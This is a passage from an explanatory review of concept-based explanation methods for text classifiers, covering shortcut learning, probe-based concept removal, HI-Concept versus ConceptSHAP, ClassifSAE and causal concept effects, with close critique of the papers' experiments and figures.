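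They also tested whether a model learns such associations. They trained BERT to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. Helpfulness plausibly doesn't depend on whether a review is positive, but they arranged the training data so that 30% of positive reviews were helpful and 30% of negative reviews were unhelpful. When they raised both figures to 80% in the test data, which reversed the association, the classifier did worse than random guessing. It had evidently learned to use sentiment as a shortcut.

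A penalty during training made the classifier less sensitive to sentiment. But Veitch and colleagues warn that ordinary data can't prove a classifier is invariant to a feature, because its predictions can be statistically independent of the feature even though changing the feature would change them. Looking for correlations between a concept and the output therefore can't replace editing the text, even when we find no correlation.

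Gardner and colleagues looked for shortcuts by giving models sentence pairs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. They compared words that had a strong statistical link to a label with words that had a weak one. For ALBERT, a relative of BERT, trained on the SNLI dataset of sentence pairs, the average probability of the linked label was higher with the strongly linked words by 14.7 percentage points for "entailment", 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". For RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, trained on a different sentence-pair dataset, RTE, the difference for "entailment" was only 2.2 points. These words clearly influence the models to some degree, but a word paired with an empty sentence is a very unusual input, so the figures don't show how often a single word decides the label of a normal pair.

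Shortcuts can also involve the arrangement of words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), an early study of sentence-pair models, looked for rules of thumb based on syntax. One such rule is that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. By this rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". Like the impact experiments, these studies used older models, so they don't show how common shortcuts are in 2026.

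Negation is a harder case than actors' names. Veitch and colleagues note that in MultiNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, a pair is much more likely to be labeled "contradiction" if its second sentence contains a word like "not". But adding "not" to a sentence often does change the true label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that spurious features that do affect the label, as negation does, are the more common type in language tasks.

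Spurious correlations limit what we can learn from a concept's impact on predictions. Removing "negation" would change the output of a model that understands the sentences, but also of one that predicts "contradiction" whenever it finds a "not". An explanation that names negation would be correct for both models. To tell them apart, we need pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "the man is asleep" entails "the man is not awake", but the second model would call the pair a contradiction.

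### When a concept's direction contains its companions

Correlations can also undermine our assumption so far that the direction for a concept represents only that concept. Many methods find the direction by training a probing classifier, or probe, such as TCAV's linear classifier, to predict the concept from the hidden state. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use features that are only correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

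The reason is that training favours a wide margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first contains what the main task needs, and the second contains the concept. The probe is trained on four texts:

- (1, 1) and (−1, 3), which have the concept
- (−1, −1) and (1, −3), which don't

The sign of the second entry always identifies the concept. A probe that uses only this entry has a margin of 1, but a probe that gives both entries equal weight has a margin of about 1.41, so training tends to produce the second probe. The two entries have the same sign in only half of the texts, but that half includes the texts where the concept is weakest, and those texts determine the margin.

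The probe's direction is then (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0, 1). Suppose the main classifier uses only the sign of the first entry, and consider two texts with hidden states (1, 3) and (1, −3). The classifier gives them the same label. If we erase the probe's direction, the hidden states become (−1, 1) and (2, −2), and the labels differ because the removal mixed the concept into the first entry. The classifier did not use the concept before the removal, but a researcher who saw the labels change would conclude that it had.

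Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had reason to consider clean, because they had trained each one only on texts with the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the label. They then applied null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and erases its direction. They varied κ, the share of texts in the probe's data in which the concept and the label match. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation between the two, and 1 means a perfect correlation.

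A successful removal would have left these classifiers unchanged. The last column shows what happened after repeated removal when κ was above 0.5.

| Texts | Main task | Concept to remove | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words | Random guessing |
| Tweets (PAN16) | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
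| Tweets (AAE) | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% |
| Artificial sentences | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Random guessing |

Correlation is only one cause of this damage. Each round deletes another direction, and on the artificial sentences accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every value of κ. But it fell faster when the correlation was higher, and on MultiNLI the classifier did better than random guessing only when there was no correlation.

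Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. With κ at 0.8 on the artificial sentences, the classifier's accuracy dropped after about seven rounds. By then, the procedure had made a clean classifier depend on sentence length, the concept it was supposed to remove. Changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

Kumar and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adjusts the hidden state so that a probe can't find the concept. On MultiNLI, this reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words, but much of that reliance remained. The method produced no significant reduction on the other three datasets.

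ConceptSHAP doesn't use probes, so these results don't apply to it directly. But it also learns directions by how well they predict, and nothing in its training objective keeps a correlated concept out of a direction. A concept called "weather" could therefore have some impact because its direction also contains a little of "mess". So correlations can give a concept that has no influence both a good predictive fit and an impact that comes from another concept.

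Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a removal method does not make a clean classifier start using the concept. A researcher could test concept explanations in a similar way, by training a classifier on data in which a concept is useless for predicting the label and seeing whether the explanation attributes any impact to that concept.

### Averaging out the confounder

In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) tried to remove confounding from concept scores. They worked with bird photographs that people had labeled with concepts such as "green back". Lighting affects both a photograph's pixels and the concepts annotators think they see, so it can create a false link between the two.

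They assume that an annotation c consists of a part that depends on the label y, a part that depends on a hidden confounder u, and random noise ε:

c = f₁(y) + h(u) + ε

If u and ε are independent of the label, they average out to the same constant for every label:

E[c | y] = f₁(y) + constant

Bahadori and Heckerman therefore replace each annotation with the average annotation for its label and train the model on these averages. This is a version of the instrumental variable method from economics, with the label as the instrument.

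The dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 312 concepts. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the annotator marked the back as definitely green, a score of 1, because of the colours and reflections. The average score for the species was 0.12, and the corrected model predicted 0.11. After the correction, the model's top five guesses included the right species for 49.3% of test photographs, up from 39.5%.

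These are good results, but they come from concept bottleneck models, which predict the concepts first and then use them to predict the label. The correction produces a better bottleneck model, whereas we want to explain a classifier that already exists. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the same correction with TCAV but report no experiment on it.

A bigger obstacle for film reviews is that the method assumes the confounder is independent of the label, which is true of the lighting in a photograph but not of "hot" in "hot mess". Suppose the average "weather" score is 0.3 for negative reviews and 0.1 for positive ones, and the averages for "directing" are 0.6 and 0.2. Replacing each review's scores with the averages for its label makes either concept a perfect predictor of the label, even though "weather" was an imperfect one before the correction.

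With 200 labels the effect is less extreme, but the averaging still doesn't remove features that regularly occur with a label. Grass would remain a good predictor of squirrels, for example. The method does help against noise unrelated to the label.

### Does more correlation widen the gap?

Zhao and colleagues claim that correlations in the data make the problem worse, so a method trained for impact has a greater advantage when correlations are strong. They base this on their images of linked shapes, where a higher p means a stronger correlation. The table compares the accuracy change for ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, the version trained for impact.

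| p | Correlation between linked shapes | Classifier's accuracy | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 95.4% | 6.1 points | 9.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.5 points | 6.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 96.1% | 6.0 points | 12.2 points | 6.2 points |

HI-Concept has a 3.3-point advantage even when the shapes are independent. Correlation can't explain that part of the gap, which is more than half of the largest difference in the table. The advantage doesn't grow between p = 0.50 and p = 0.65, but then nearly doubles.

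This last increase comes from a rise in HI-Concept's figure. ConceptSHAP's accuracy change, like its average impact, is almost the same at p = 0.75 as with no correlation.

The average impact supports the claim somewhat more. HI-Concept's lead on that measure grows from 0.032 without any correlation to 0.046 and then to 0.054. But the lead without correlation is again more than half of the final lead.

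The classifier's accuracy may matter more than the correlation. With both methods, accuracy changes least at p = 0.65, where the classifier is most accurate. A more accurate classifier may also be more confident, and removing a concept often has little effect on a confident prediction. Three runs are too few to rule out chance.

The design also leaves open whether the classifier uses the irrelevant shapes as shortcuts or whether they only appear alongside the relevant ones. The irrelevant shapes don't affect the true labels, but when one usually appears with a relevant shape, a classifier can learn to use it as additional evidence, and a correct explanation should then include it. Erasing that shape from the images and running the classifier again would show whether the classifier uses it.

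A better experiment would train one classifier and vary the correlation only in the images that the concept method learns from. Kumar and colleagues similarly kept a clean classifier fixed and varied the probe's data. With the classifier fixed, any change in the concepts would be due to the correlation. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

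### Do pretrained models suffer more?

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that pretrained models contain more spurious correlations, because they have more parameters and have already learned from large amounts of text. They cite HI-Concept's larger improvements on pretrained models as support. The next table shows how much higher HI-Concept scored than ConceptSHAP on each classifier. Only the small transformer was not pretrained.

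| Classifier | Accuracy change, IMDB | Accuracy change, AG-News | Average impact, IMDB | Average impact, AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | +9.8 points | +7.1 points | +0.119 | +0.046 |
| BERT | +8.9 points | +6.1 points | +0.049 | +0.033 |
| T5 | +42.3 points | +72.4 points | +0.153 | +0.075 |
| Llama-7B | +27.1 points | +25.0 points | +0.037 | +0.037 |

The improvement is smaller for BERT than for the small transformer on both datasets and both measures. On IMDB, it is smaller even though Zhao and colleagues gave impact three times its usual weight when they trained HI-Concept for BERT. The large improvements in accuracy change are all for T5 and Llama, the two models for which ConceptSHAP's surrogates failed. Removing a concept from a failed surrogate usually can't reduce accuracy much, so almost any working surrogate will appear to have more influential concepts. For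 Llama, the improvement in average impact is smaller than for the small transformer, even though the baseline failed.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of pretraining, because the four classifiers also differ in size, architecture and type of output. One could isolate that effect by training the same architecture twice on the same reviews, once from random settings and once from pretrained ones. One would then compare the concepts only if the surrogates for both versions worked, and would remove the concepts from the real hidden states as well as from the surrogates.

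## Do concepts trained for high impact explain the model better?

A search for predictive concepts can return concepts that hardly affect the output. One remedy is to make impact part of the search, as Zhao and colleagues designed HI-Concept (from "high-impact concepts") to do. It keeps ConceptSHAP's concept scores, decoder and regulariser, and adds two terms to the training objective. The resulting concepts have much more impact on the surrogate, but it is less clear that they explain the classifier better.

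### Four losses

HI-Concept's training minimises a sum of four losses. The prediction loss compares the surrogate's label probabilities with the classifier's:

L_pred = −Σ_b h_b(Φ(x)) × log h_b(g(v(x)))

The sum runs over the labels b. Yeh and colleagues trained their surrogate to predict the true label, but here the surrogate is trained to match the classifier's output, including its mistakes. If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 90% for a favourable review, the loss is lowest when the surrogate does the same.

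The regulariser, L_reg, is the one from ConceptSHAP with its sign reversed, because training now minimises the objective. Its weights are 0.1 for keeping concepts close to real texts and 0.5 for keeping concepts apart from each other.

The auto-encoding loss is the average squared difference between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one, where d is the number of entries:

L_enc = (1/d) × ‖Φ(x) − g(v(x))‖²

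ConceptSHAP's decoder only has to produce some hidden state that leads to the right label. Zhao and colleagues want the scores to be components of the real hidden state, so that removing one is meaningful.

The causality loss uses the change in the surrogate's output when a concept's score becomes zero:

L_cau = −Σ_{cᵢ ∈ S} Σ_x |h(g(v(x) with cᵢ = 0)) − h(g(v(x)))|

S is a set of concepts to remove. Because of the minus sign, a larger change in the output gives a lower loss, whether or not the new output makes sense for a text without those concepts.

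The full objective is

L = L_pred + L_reg + λ_e L_enc + λ_c L_cau

Both weights are 1 in the experiments, except that λ_c is 3 for BERT on IMDB. A higher λ_c usually raises impact and lowers recovery accuracy.

Training makes 100 passes over the data. For the first 50, the causality loss is off and the surrogate learns to imitate the classifier. The causality loss is then turned on, the decoder is frozen, and only the concept vectors keep changing. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two objectives conflict, so using both from the start usually leads to low accuracy. They also exempt the last concept from the causality loss. This "context concept" can hold information the decoder needs to rebuild the hidden state, and they leave it out of the final explanation.

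The paper describes the choice of S in two ways. The main text describes removing the concept most similar to the input, while the appendix recommends removing concepts at random with a probability of 0.2. According to the appendix, always removing the strongest concept can spread impact very unevenly.

### Equal fit, unequal impact

The table gives HI-Concept's results for the same eight classifier-dataset pairs on which ConceptSHAP and the other baselines often had little impact.

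| Dataset and classifier | Recovery accuracy | Average impact | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small transformer | 88.78% | 0.150 | 11.06 points |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.97% | 0.099 | 8.99 points |
| IMDB, T5 | 99.50% | 0.153 | 62.47 points |
| IMDB, Llama-7B | 87.87% | 0.042 | 28.69 points |
| AG-News, small transformer | 99.50% | 0.046 | 7.12 points |
| AG-News, BERT | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54 points |
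| AG-News, T5 | 99.46% | 0.075 | 72.37 points |
| AG-News, Llama-7B | 81.52% | 0.039 | 27.79 points |

HI-Concept has the largest accuracy change of the five methods in every row and the largest average impact in all but one. This sometimes comes with a worse predictive fit. For BERT on IMDB, where λ_c was 3, its recovery accuracy is the lowest of the five, and for Llama it is below PCA's on both datasets.

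For BERT on AG-News, HI-Concept's strongest concept has an impact of 0.130, slightly less than the 0.134 of ConceptSHAP's strongest. HI-Concept's average is higher because more of its concepts have some impact. A user who looks only at the top concept would see a different concept after switching to HI-Concept, but not one with more impact. ConceptSHAP's top concept mixes technology words with "red", "super" and "game", while most of the keywords for HI-Concept's, such as "bush", "china" and "peoples", suggest world news.

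The comparison between methods also uses different thresholds, and several baseline surrogates failed. The ablation study, in which Zhao and colleagues left out one loss at a time, is more informative. Its caption lists IMDB, but the text describes BERT on AG-News, and the full method's figures match that model and dataset.

| Version | Recovery accuracy | Average impact | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
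| Full HI-Concept | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54 points |
| Without the causality loss | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95 points |
| Without the auto-encoding loss | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11 points |
| Without the regulariser | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23 points |
| Without the prediction loss | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41 points |

The surrogate's recovery accuracy differs by only 0.02 points with and without the causality loss, which is one or two of the 7,600 test articles. But with the causality loss, the accuracy change is 3.6 times as large and the average impact is twice as large. Recovery accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either set of concepts.

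Impact alone is no better a guide to how well concepts explain the model. The version without the prediction loss has the largest accuracy change in the table, but its surrogate's predictions differ from BERT's on almost a third of the articles. Zhao and colleagues say that such results can't be trusted.

BERT is identical in all five rows, so switching a loss on or off didn't change what it relies on to sort news articles. Part of any concept's impact therefore comes from how the researchers built the explanation. The causality loss may have moved the concepts towards directions that BERT uses, or it may have made the surrogate more sensitive to the removal of a score. The ablation results fit both possibilities, and they come from a single random seed, as do all the experiments in the paper.

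### Scoring a method on its own objective

The causality loss is, up to scaling, the negative of the average impact on the training texts, and the main results report average impact on the test texts. A high score therefore shows that the training worked and carried over to new texts, as we would expect from a method trained for impact. Le Bail and colleagues also describe HI-Concept's lead in their own comparison as expected from its training objective.

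Zhao and colleagues offer other evidence, such as the accuracy change and the insertion test, but both measures use the surrogate that the causality loss helped to train. The human study, discussed below, is the only evaluation that doesn't rely on removing or restoring concept scores. In their limitations section, Zhao and colleagues say that HI-Concept should assist users and not count as ground truth.

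Another problem is that HI-Concept deletes concepts with an impact close to zero after training, which raises the average impact without changing anything else. If two of ten concepts each have an accuracy change of 20 points and the rest have none, the average is 4 points over all ten and 20 points over the two that remain.

The paper doesn't say whether the main results use the filter, but the figures for T5 on AG-News suggest that they might. In the insertion test, HI-Concept's surrogate reached 49.7% recovery with six concepts and 99.5% with seven, and the last three added nothing. If removing any one of those three also makes no difference, then removing the seventh lowers recovery by about 50 points, and removing any of the first six can lower it by at most 99.5. The average over ten concepts can therefore be at most about 65 points, but the reported accuracy change is 72.37. Leaving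 out the context concept as well raises the limit to about 72 points, still slightly below the reported figure. Either the average covers fewer concepts or the two results come from different runs.

The 2023 version of Zhao and colleagues' paper reports the same recovery accuracy for this pair but an accuracy change of 52.20 points, which ten concepts could produce. For T5 on IMDB, the accuracy change rose from 38.34 to 62.47 points between the versions, while recovery accuracy again stayed the same. The later version doesn't explain the increases.

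ConceptSHAP evidently kept its weak concepts, since the published examples include one with an impact of 0.000. Zhao and colleagues contrast that concept with HI-Concept's weakest, which has an impact of 0.003 and still contains words related to a topic. If the filter had already removed HI-Concept's weaker concepts, this comparison would automatically favour HI-Concept.

### Can training create an influence that the classifier lacks?

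HI-Concept can give a concept influence in the surrogate, where the researchers measure it, but it can't add to the concept's influence on the classifier, because the classifier's weights don't change.

The auto-encoding loss is meant to prevent this, but it may not be enough. Recall the model that uses a feature z and ignores another feature, e, which has a correlation of 0.99 with z. Suppose the explanation has room for only one concept, and set aside the threshold. If the concept is e, the best decoder writes e into the second entry and 0.99e into the first. The auto-encoding loss is then

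½ × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.01

If the concept is z, the auto-encoding loss is exactly the same, because the error moves to the second entry. This loss therefore doesn't distinguish the used feature from the unused one. The prediction loss is lower for z, since the sign of e disagrees with the model's label on 4.5% of texts. But the causality loss is nearly the same for both, because removing the only concept leaves the surrogate with the same output for every text.

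HI-Concept could work as intended with two concepts. If the decoder copies z and e into their proper places, removing e doesn't change the model's prediction. The causality loss then pushes the second concept away from e and towards something the model uses. So the result depends on how completely the scores describe the hidden state. Ten scores leave out a great deal of a hidden state with 768 entries, such as BERT's.

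The auto-encoding loss also compares a real hidden state only with the reconstruction made before any score is set to zero. After a score is set to zero, the decoder has no correct hidden state to match, and the causality loss rewards whichever result changes the output most. Freezing the decoder in the second half of training limits this problem, because the decoder can't learn to produce bad reconstructions when a score is zero. But the concept vectors can still turn towards directions to which the frozen decoder is especially sensitive.

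The causality loss can also favour concepts that combine many ideas. In the earlier review, ten concepts contribute equally to a logit difference of 6, so removing any one of them lowers the probability of "negative" by only about 0.002. A surrogate could instead put the whole 6 into one score and leave the other nine empty. The probability would be the same, but removing that score would lower it by almost 0.5. The average impact over the ten concepts would then be about 0.05, which is 25 times higher for the same classifier and review, even though the explanation no longer distinguishes bad acting from a bad plot.

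In the extreme case, a concept that only encoded the predicted label would have a very large impact but explain nothing. The experiments hint that training for impact moves concepts in this direction. When Zhao and colleagues tried different numbers of concepts for BERT on AG-News, impact was highest with five, which they note is close to the number of labels. With 50 or 100 concepts, the surrogate failed to learn.

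### What a flexible mapping can achieve

Research on causal abstraction gives a more general reason for caution. Researchers propose a simple algorithm and test whether a network implements it. They search for a mapping from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, replace one variable with its value from another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Because the test intervenes on the network, it seems to provide causal evidence, which predictive fit does not.

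Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a test can be empty. If the mapping can be any invertible function, then any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states, so no information is lost.
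- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The experiments also included networks that can't do the task. One sentence introduced Juana and Kristi and ended with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word was "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names in a single inner variable. Reversing that order in the variable should change the answer to "Kristi".

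Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentences. The algorithm could also be aligned, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, even though they never learned the task. With a linear mapping, accuracy was close to perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

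The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues stress that the mapping may not be learnable from limited data and may not work on new inputs. In their experiments with a small network that compared pairs of vectors, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a non-linear mapping, which they attribute to the mapping's limited capacity.

The theorem doesn't apply to HI-Concept, whose ten scores don't form an invertible mapping and whose decoder is a fairly small network. But HI-Concept also intervenes through a non-linear mapping trained to do well on the intervention, and its target is easier to meet. Any large change in the output satisfies the causality loss, while causal abstraction requires the output to change to a particular answer.

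One could test HI-Concept's concepts by erasing their directions from the classifier's own hidden states, without using the decoder. If the classifier's outputs changed about as much as the surrogate's, the concepts would have a real impact on the classifier itself. For classifiers with a linear layer right after the concepts, one could calculate the impact directly from that layer's weights. Zhao and colleagues report neither test.

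### Do people predict the classifier better?

Zhao and colleagues ran a human study to test whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's output. They chose 100 AG-News articles at random and recruited four PhD students working in areas related to AI. The volunteers first guessed the classifier's topic label from the plain article. They then saw the same articles with highlighted words and topic keywords, which GPT-3.5 had summarised in a short label. The comparison also included Polyjuice, a method that explains a prediction by generating altered versions of the text.

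| Help given | Correct predictions | Seconds per question | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 80.5% | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Polyjuice | 73.5% | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 72.5% | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 68.5% | 10.6 | 2.7 |

HI-Concept's explanations raised volunteers' accuracy by 8 points, while ConceptSHAP's lowered it by 4. This is the best evidence for HI-Concept, because the volunteers' answers don't depend on how the researchers define impact.

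However, the sample is small. Four volunteers with 50 answers each would give 200 answers per row, which fits the percentages. If we treat those answers as independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point gain runs from about 0 to 16 points. The evidence for the 12-point lead over ConceptSHAP is stronger, but one volunteer's habits could affect either result.

The volunteers also saw the articles in a fixed order: first plain, then with ConceptSHAP's explanations, then with HI-Concept's. (The paper doesn't say where Polyjuice came.) By the time they reached HI-Concept's, practice and having seen the articles before could have helped them. Familiarity didn't prevent the drop with ConceptSHAP, so it may not have helped much, but misleading highlights could have hidden a benefit. Randomising the order, or giving each volunteer different articles for each method, would have removed this doubt, which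 the paper doesn't discuss.

In this task, an explanation can also reveal the label without giving a reason for it, because a concept score comes from the hidden state that the classifier uses for its prediction. If the summary for an article read "sports", a volunteer could choose "sports" and usually be right, and an explanation that displayed only the predicted label would score 100%.

Zhao and colleagues argue for high-impact concepts because users should be able to predict what the model will do when a feature changes, but the study never changed a feature. A more direct test would show volunteers an article and its explanation, delete or replace the passage that expresses a concept, and ask them to predict the model's new label.

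The 2023 version describes a different study, in which four annotators chose up to three words per article that they thought had caused the label. Zhao and colleagues then calculated how much weight each method gave to those words, which averaged 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. This score measures agreement with people's ideas of a good reason. It would penalise a method that correctly reported a shortcut, since few annotators would choose a word that ought to be irrelevant.

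### Five methods on seven models

Le Bail and colleagues provide an independent test of HI-Concept. Their experiments with ConceptSHAP were part of a comparison of five methods on the same seven models and four datasets. Besides ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, they tested:

- Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method that splits hidden states into components that are as independent of each other as possible.
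- A standard sparse autoencoder, set to keep the ten strongest features for each text. A classifier trained afterwards selects 20 features as concepts.
- ClassifSAE, their own variant of the sparse autoencoder.

ClassifSAE trains the sparse autoencoder together with a small linear classifier, which learns to reproduce the language model's label from a chosen subset of the features. This concentrates information about the label in that subset. Another loss penalises any feature that is active in more than 10% of the texts in a batch. Neither loss involves removing a concept, and training doesn't run the language model's upper layers, so it doesn't directly optimise ClassifSAE's impact.

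The table shows the conditional label-flip rates, again for removal from the surrogate. Le Bail and colleagues averaged them over the four datasets.

| Model | ICA | ConceptSHAP | Sparse autoencoder | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5% | 6.6% | 2.0% | 9.9% | 29.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 14.0% | 33.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 2.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
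| Pythia-1B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-J | 3.1% | 2.9% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 11.6% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 2.4% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 7.3% |

ICA also had good predictive fit but little impact. Its surrogates recovered 98.2% of the labels on average over the seven models, but removing a concept flipped only about 3%. HI-Concept's surrogates recovered 99.2%, and removing an active concept flipped 21%.

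HI-Concept beat ConceptSHAP on 26 of the 28 pairs of model and dataset. This supports the causality loss much better than the original comparison did, because ConceptSHAP's surrogates worked here too. But the loss didn't have a reliable effect. HI-Concept's flip rate ranged from 81.3% for DeBERTa on AG-News to 0.5% for Llama on IMDB. In the Llama case the surrogate recovered 99.6% of the labels, so even concepts trained for impact can fit well and have almost no impact. ClassifSAE's concepts for the same model and dataset had a flip rate of 22.3%.

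Le Bail and colleagues rank ClassifSAE second for impact after HI-Concept, but ClassifSAE is ahead of HI-Concept on 14 of the 28 individual pairs. Much of HI-Concept's lead in the average comes from IMDB, where it won for every model except Llama.

Some of HI-Concept's highest values are hard to believe as descriptions of a classifier. For GPT-J on IMDB, a concept was active in 74% of reviews on average, and removing it flipped the label 59% of the time. If all 20 concepts were in use, a typical review would have about 15 active concepts, and removing any one of about nine of them would flip the label. The average review has 234 words and probably several signs of the reviewer's opinion, so one would expect the classifier to be less fragile than that. ConceptSHAP's surrogate for the same classifier had a flip rate of 0.00%, yet both surrogates recovered more than 99.7% of GPT-J's labels.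 The two surrogates can't both accurately describe how much the classifier depends on single concepts, unless their concepts are of very different kinds.

ClassifSAE's decoder is linear, so removing a feature only subtracts that feature's direction from the rebuilt hidden state. This makes the decoder less likely to introduce an influence that the feature doesn't have in the original model. But the evaluation sets all features outside the chosen 20 to zero, so the rebuilt state is only a partial copy of the original even before a feature is removed, and the flip rates are still measured on a surrogate for the model.

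### Impact and interpretability

High impact is of little use to a reader who can't tell what a concept means. Le Bail and colleagues introduced ConceptSim to measure how clear a concept's meaning is without using human judges. They take all the texts that activate a concept, turn each into a vector with a separate language model, and calculate the average cosine similarity between pairs. If the texts have a common theme, their vectors should be similar. The researchers then adjust the scores for how similar the texts in each dataset already are. The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from the researchers' published figures.

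| Method | Recovery accuracy | Conditional label-flip rate | Adjusted ConceptSim | Share of texts that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |

HI-Concept has a lower ConceptSim than ConceptSHAP for all seven models, so training for impact made the concepts less coherent by this measure. The trade-off that Le Bail and colleagues see between causal effect and interpretability is not strict. ClassifSAE does better than ConceptSHAP on both measures for every model, and better than HI-Concept on both for Llama.

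The breadth of the concepts probably explains part of the pattern. A concept that is active in half of all news articles can hardly have a narrow theme, and if a surrogate relies heavily on a few broad concepts, its predictions will change a lot when it loses one. ClassifSAE penalises features that are active too often. On Pythia-1B with AG-News, Le Bail and colleagues found that this penalty mostly improved ConceptSim, while the jointly trained classifier mostly improved impact.

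The conditional flip rate also favours narrow concepts. Multiplying the average flip rates by the average activation rates gives a rough global value of 11% for HI-Concept and just over 1% for ClassifSAE. A ClassifSAE concept often matters when it occurs, but it affects few texts overall. ConceptSim favours concepts whose texts share a topic. A concept such as sarcasm could be clear to a reader and still score badly, because sarcastic texts cover many topics.

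Removing several features at once gave some evidence that features were redundant. For Pythia-1B on AG-News, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each feature to the topic on which it was most active, then removed growing shares of each topic's features. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily. Removing the standard sparse autoencoder's features had less effect at first, but once all of a topic's features were gone, accuracy had fallen about as much as with ClassifSAE. Removing only one of the standard autoencoder's active features flipped just 2.9% of labels. Many of these features seem to have carried overlapping information, so their low individual impact didn't mean that they were irrelevant.

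ClassifSAE also trains faster. For Llama on AG-News, it took 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept, both of which have to run the language model's upper layers repeatedly.

Both research groups illustrate their methods with misclassified basketball reports. BERT classified a report on an Olympic game between the United States and Spain as "sports", but the dataset labels it "world". Zhao and colleagues write that HI-Concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, which makes the prediction easy to understand. ConceptSHAP highlighted uninformative phrases such as "on thursday".

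In the other case, Pythia-1B classified a report on Lithuania's victory over the United States as "world" instead of "sports". Le Bail and colleagues found no helpful pattern in HI-Concept's highlights. ClassifSAE had two active concepts related to sport and a third related to world events. The third responded strongly to the news agency's name in "(AFP) AFP". The researchers conclude that this concept led to the mistake, probably because the agency's name is common in world news. If so, the classifier uses the name as a shortcut. Deleting the name and running Pythia again would test that explanation, but they don't report doing this.

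## How do concept explanations compare with known causal effects?

A researcher can test an explanation without a surrogate by changing a concept in the text, for example by deleting the news agency's name. The researcher runs the original model on both versions and checks whether the explanation predicted the change in output. The model processes both texts in the normal way, so no decoder can create or hide an effect.

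### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such an experiment measures. For a classifier f and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

This is an average treatment effect with the concept as the treatment. The subscript g stands for the process that turns concepts into an input, such as a customer writing about her meal. The effect depends on that process as well as on the classifier, because there are many ways to express a concept in a text.

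Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, use an individual version for a single text x. In practice they calculate it as

ICaCE = f(x with C changed) − f(x)

Strictly, the first term is an average over all the texts the same writer might have produced in the same situation if C alone had been different. One rewritten text is a single sample from that set.

Zhao and colleagues call their average impact the "causal concept effect", but it differs from Goyal and colleagues' measure of the same name. Zhao and colleagues calculate it by removing a score from the surrogate, without changing the text, and they ignore the sign of each change. Their concepts are directions found during training, while Goyal and colleagues' concepts are things a person can put into an input.

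Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect because explanations can reflect correlation rather than influence. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Despite this correlation, with enough training data, swapping a bar's colour didn't change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. When the researchers balanced the colours, TCAV's score was also zero.

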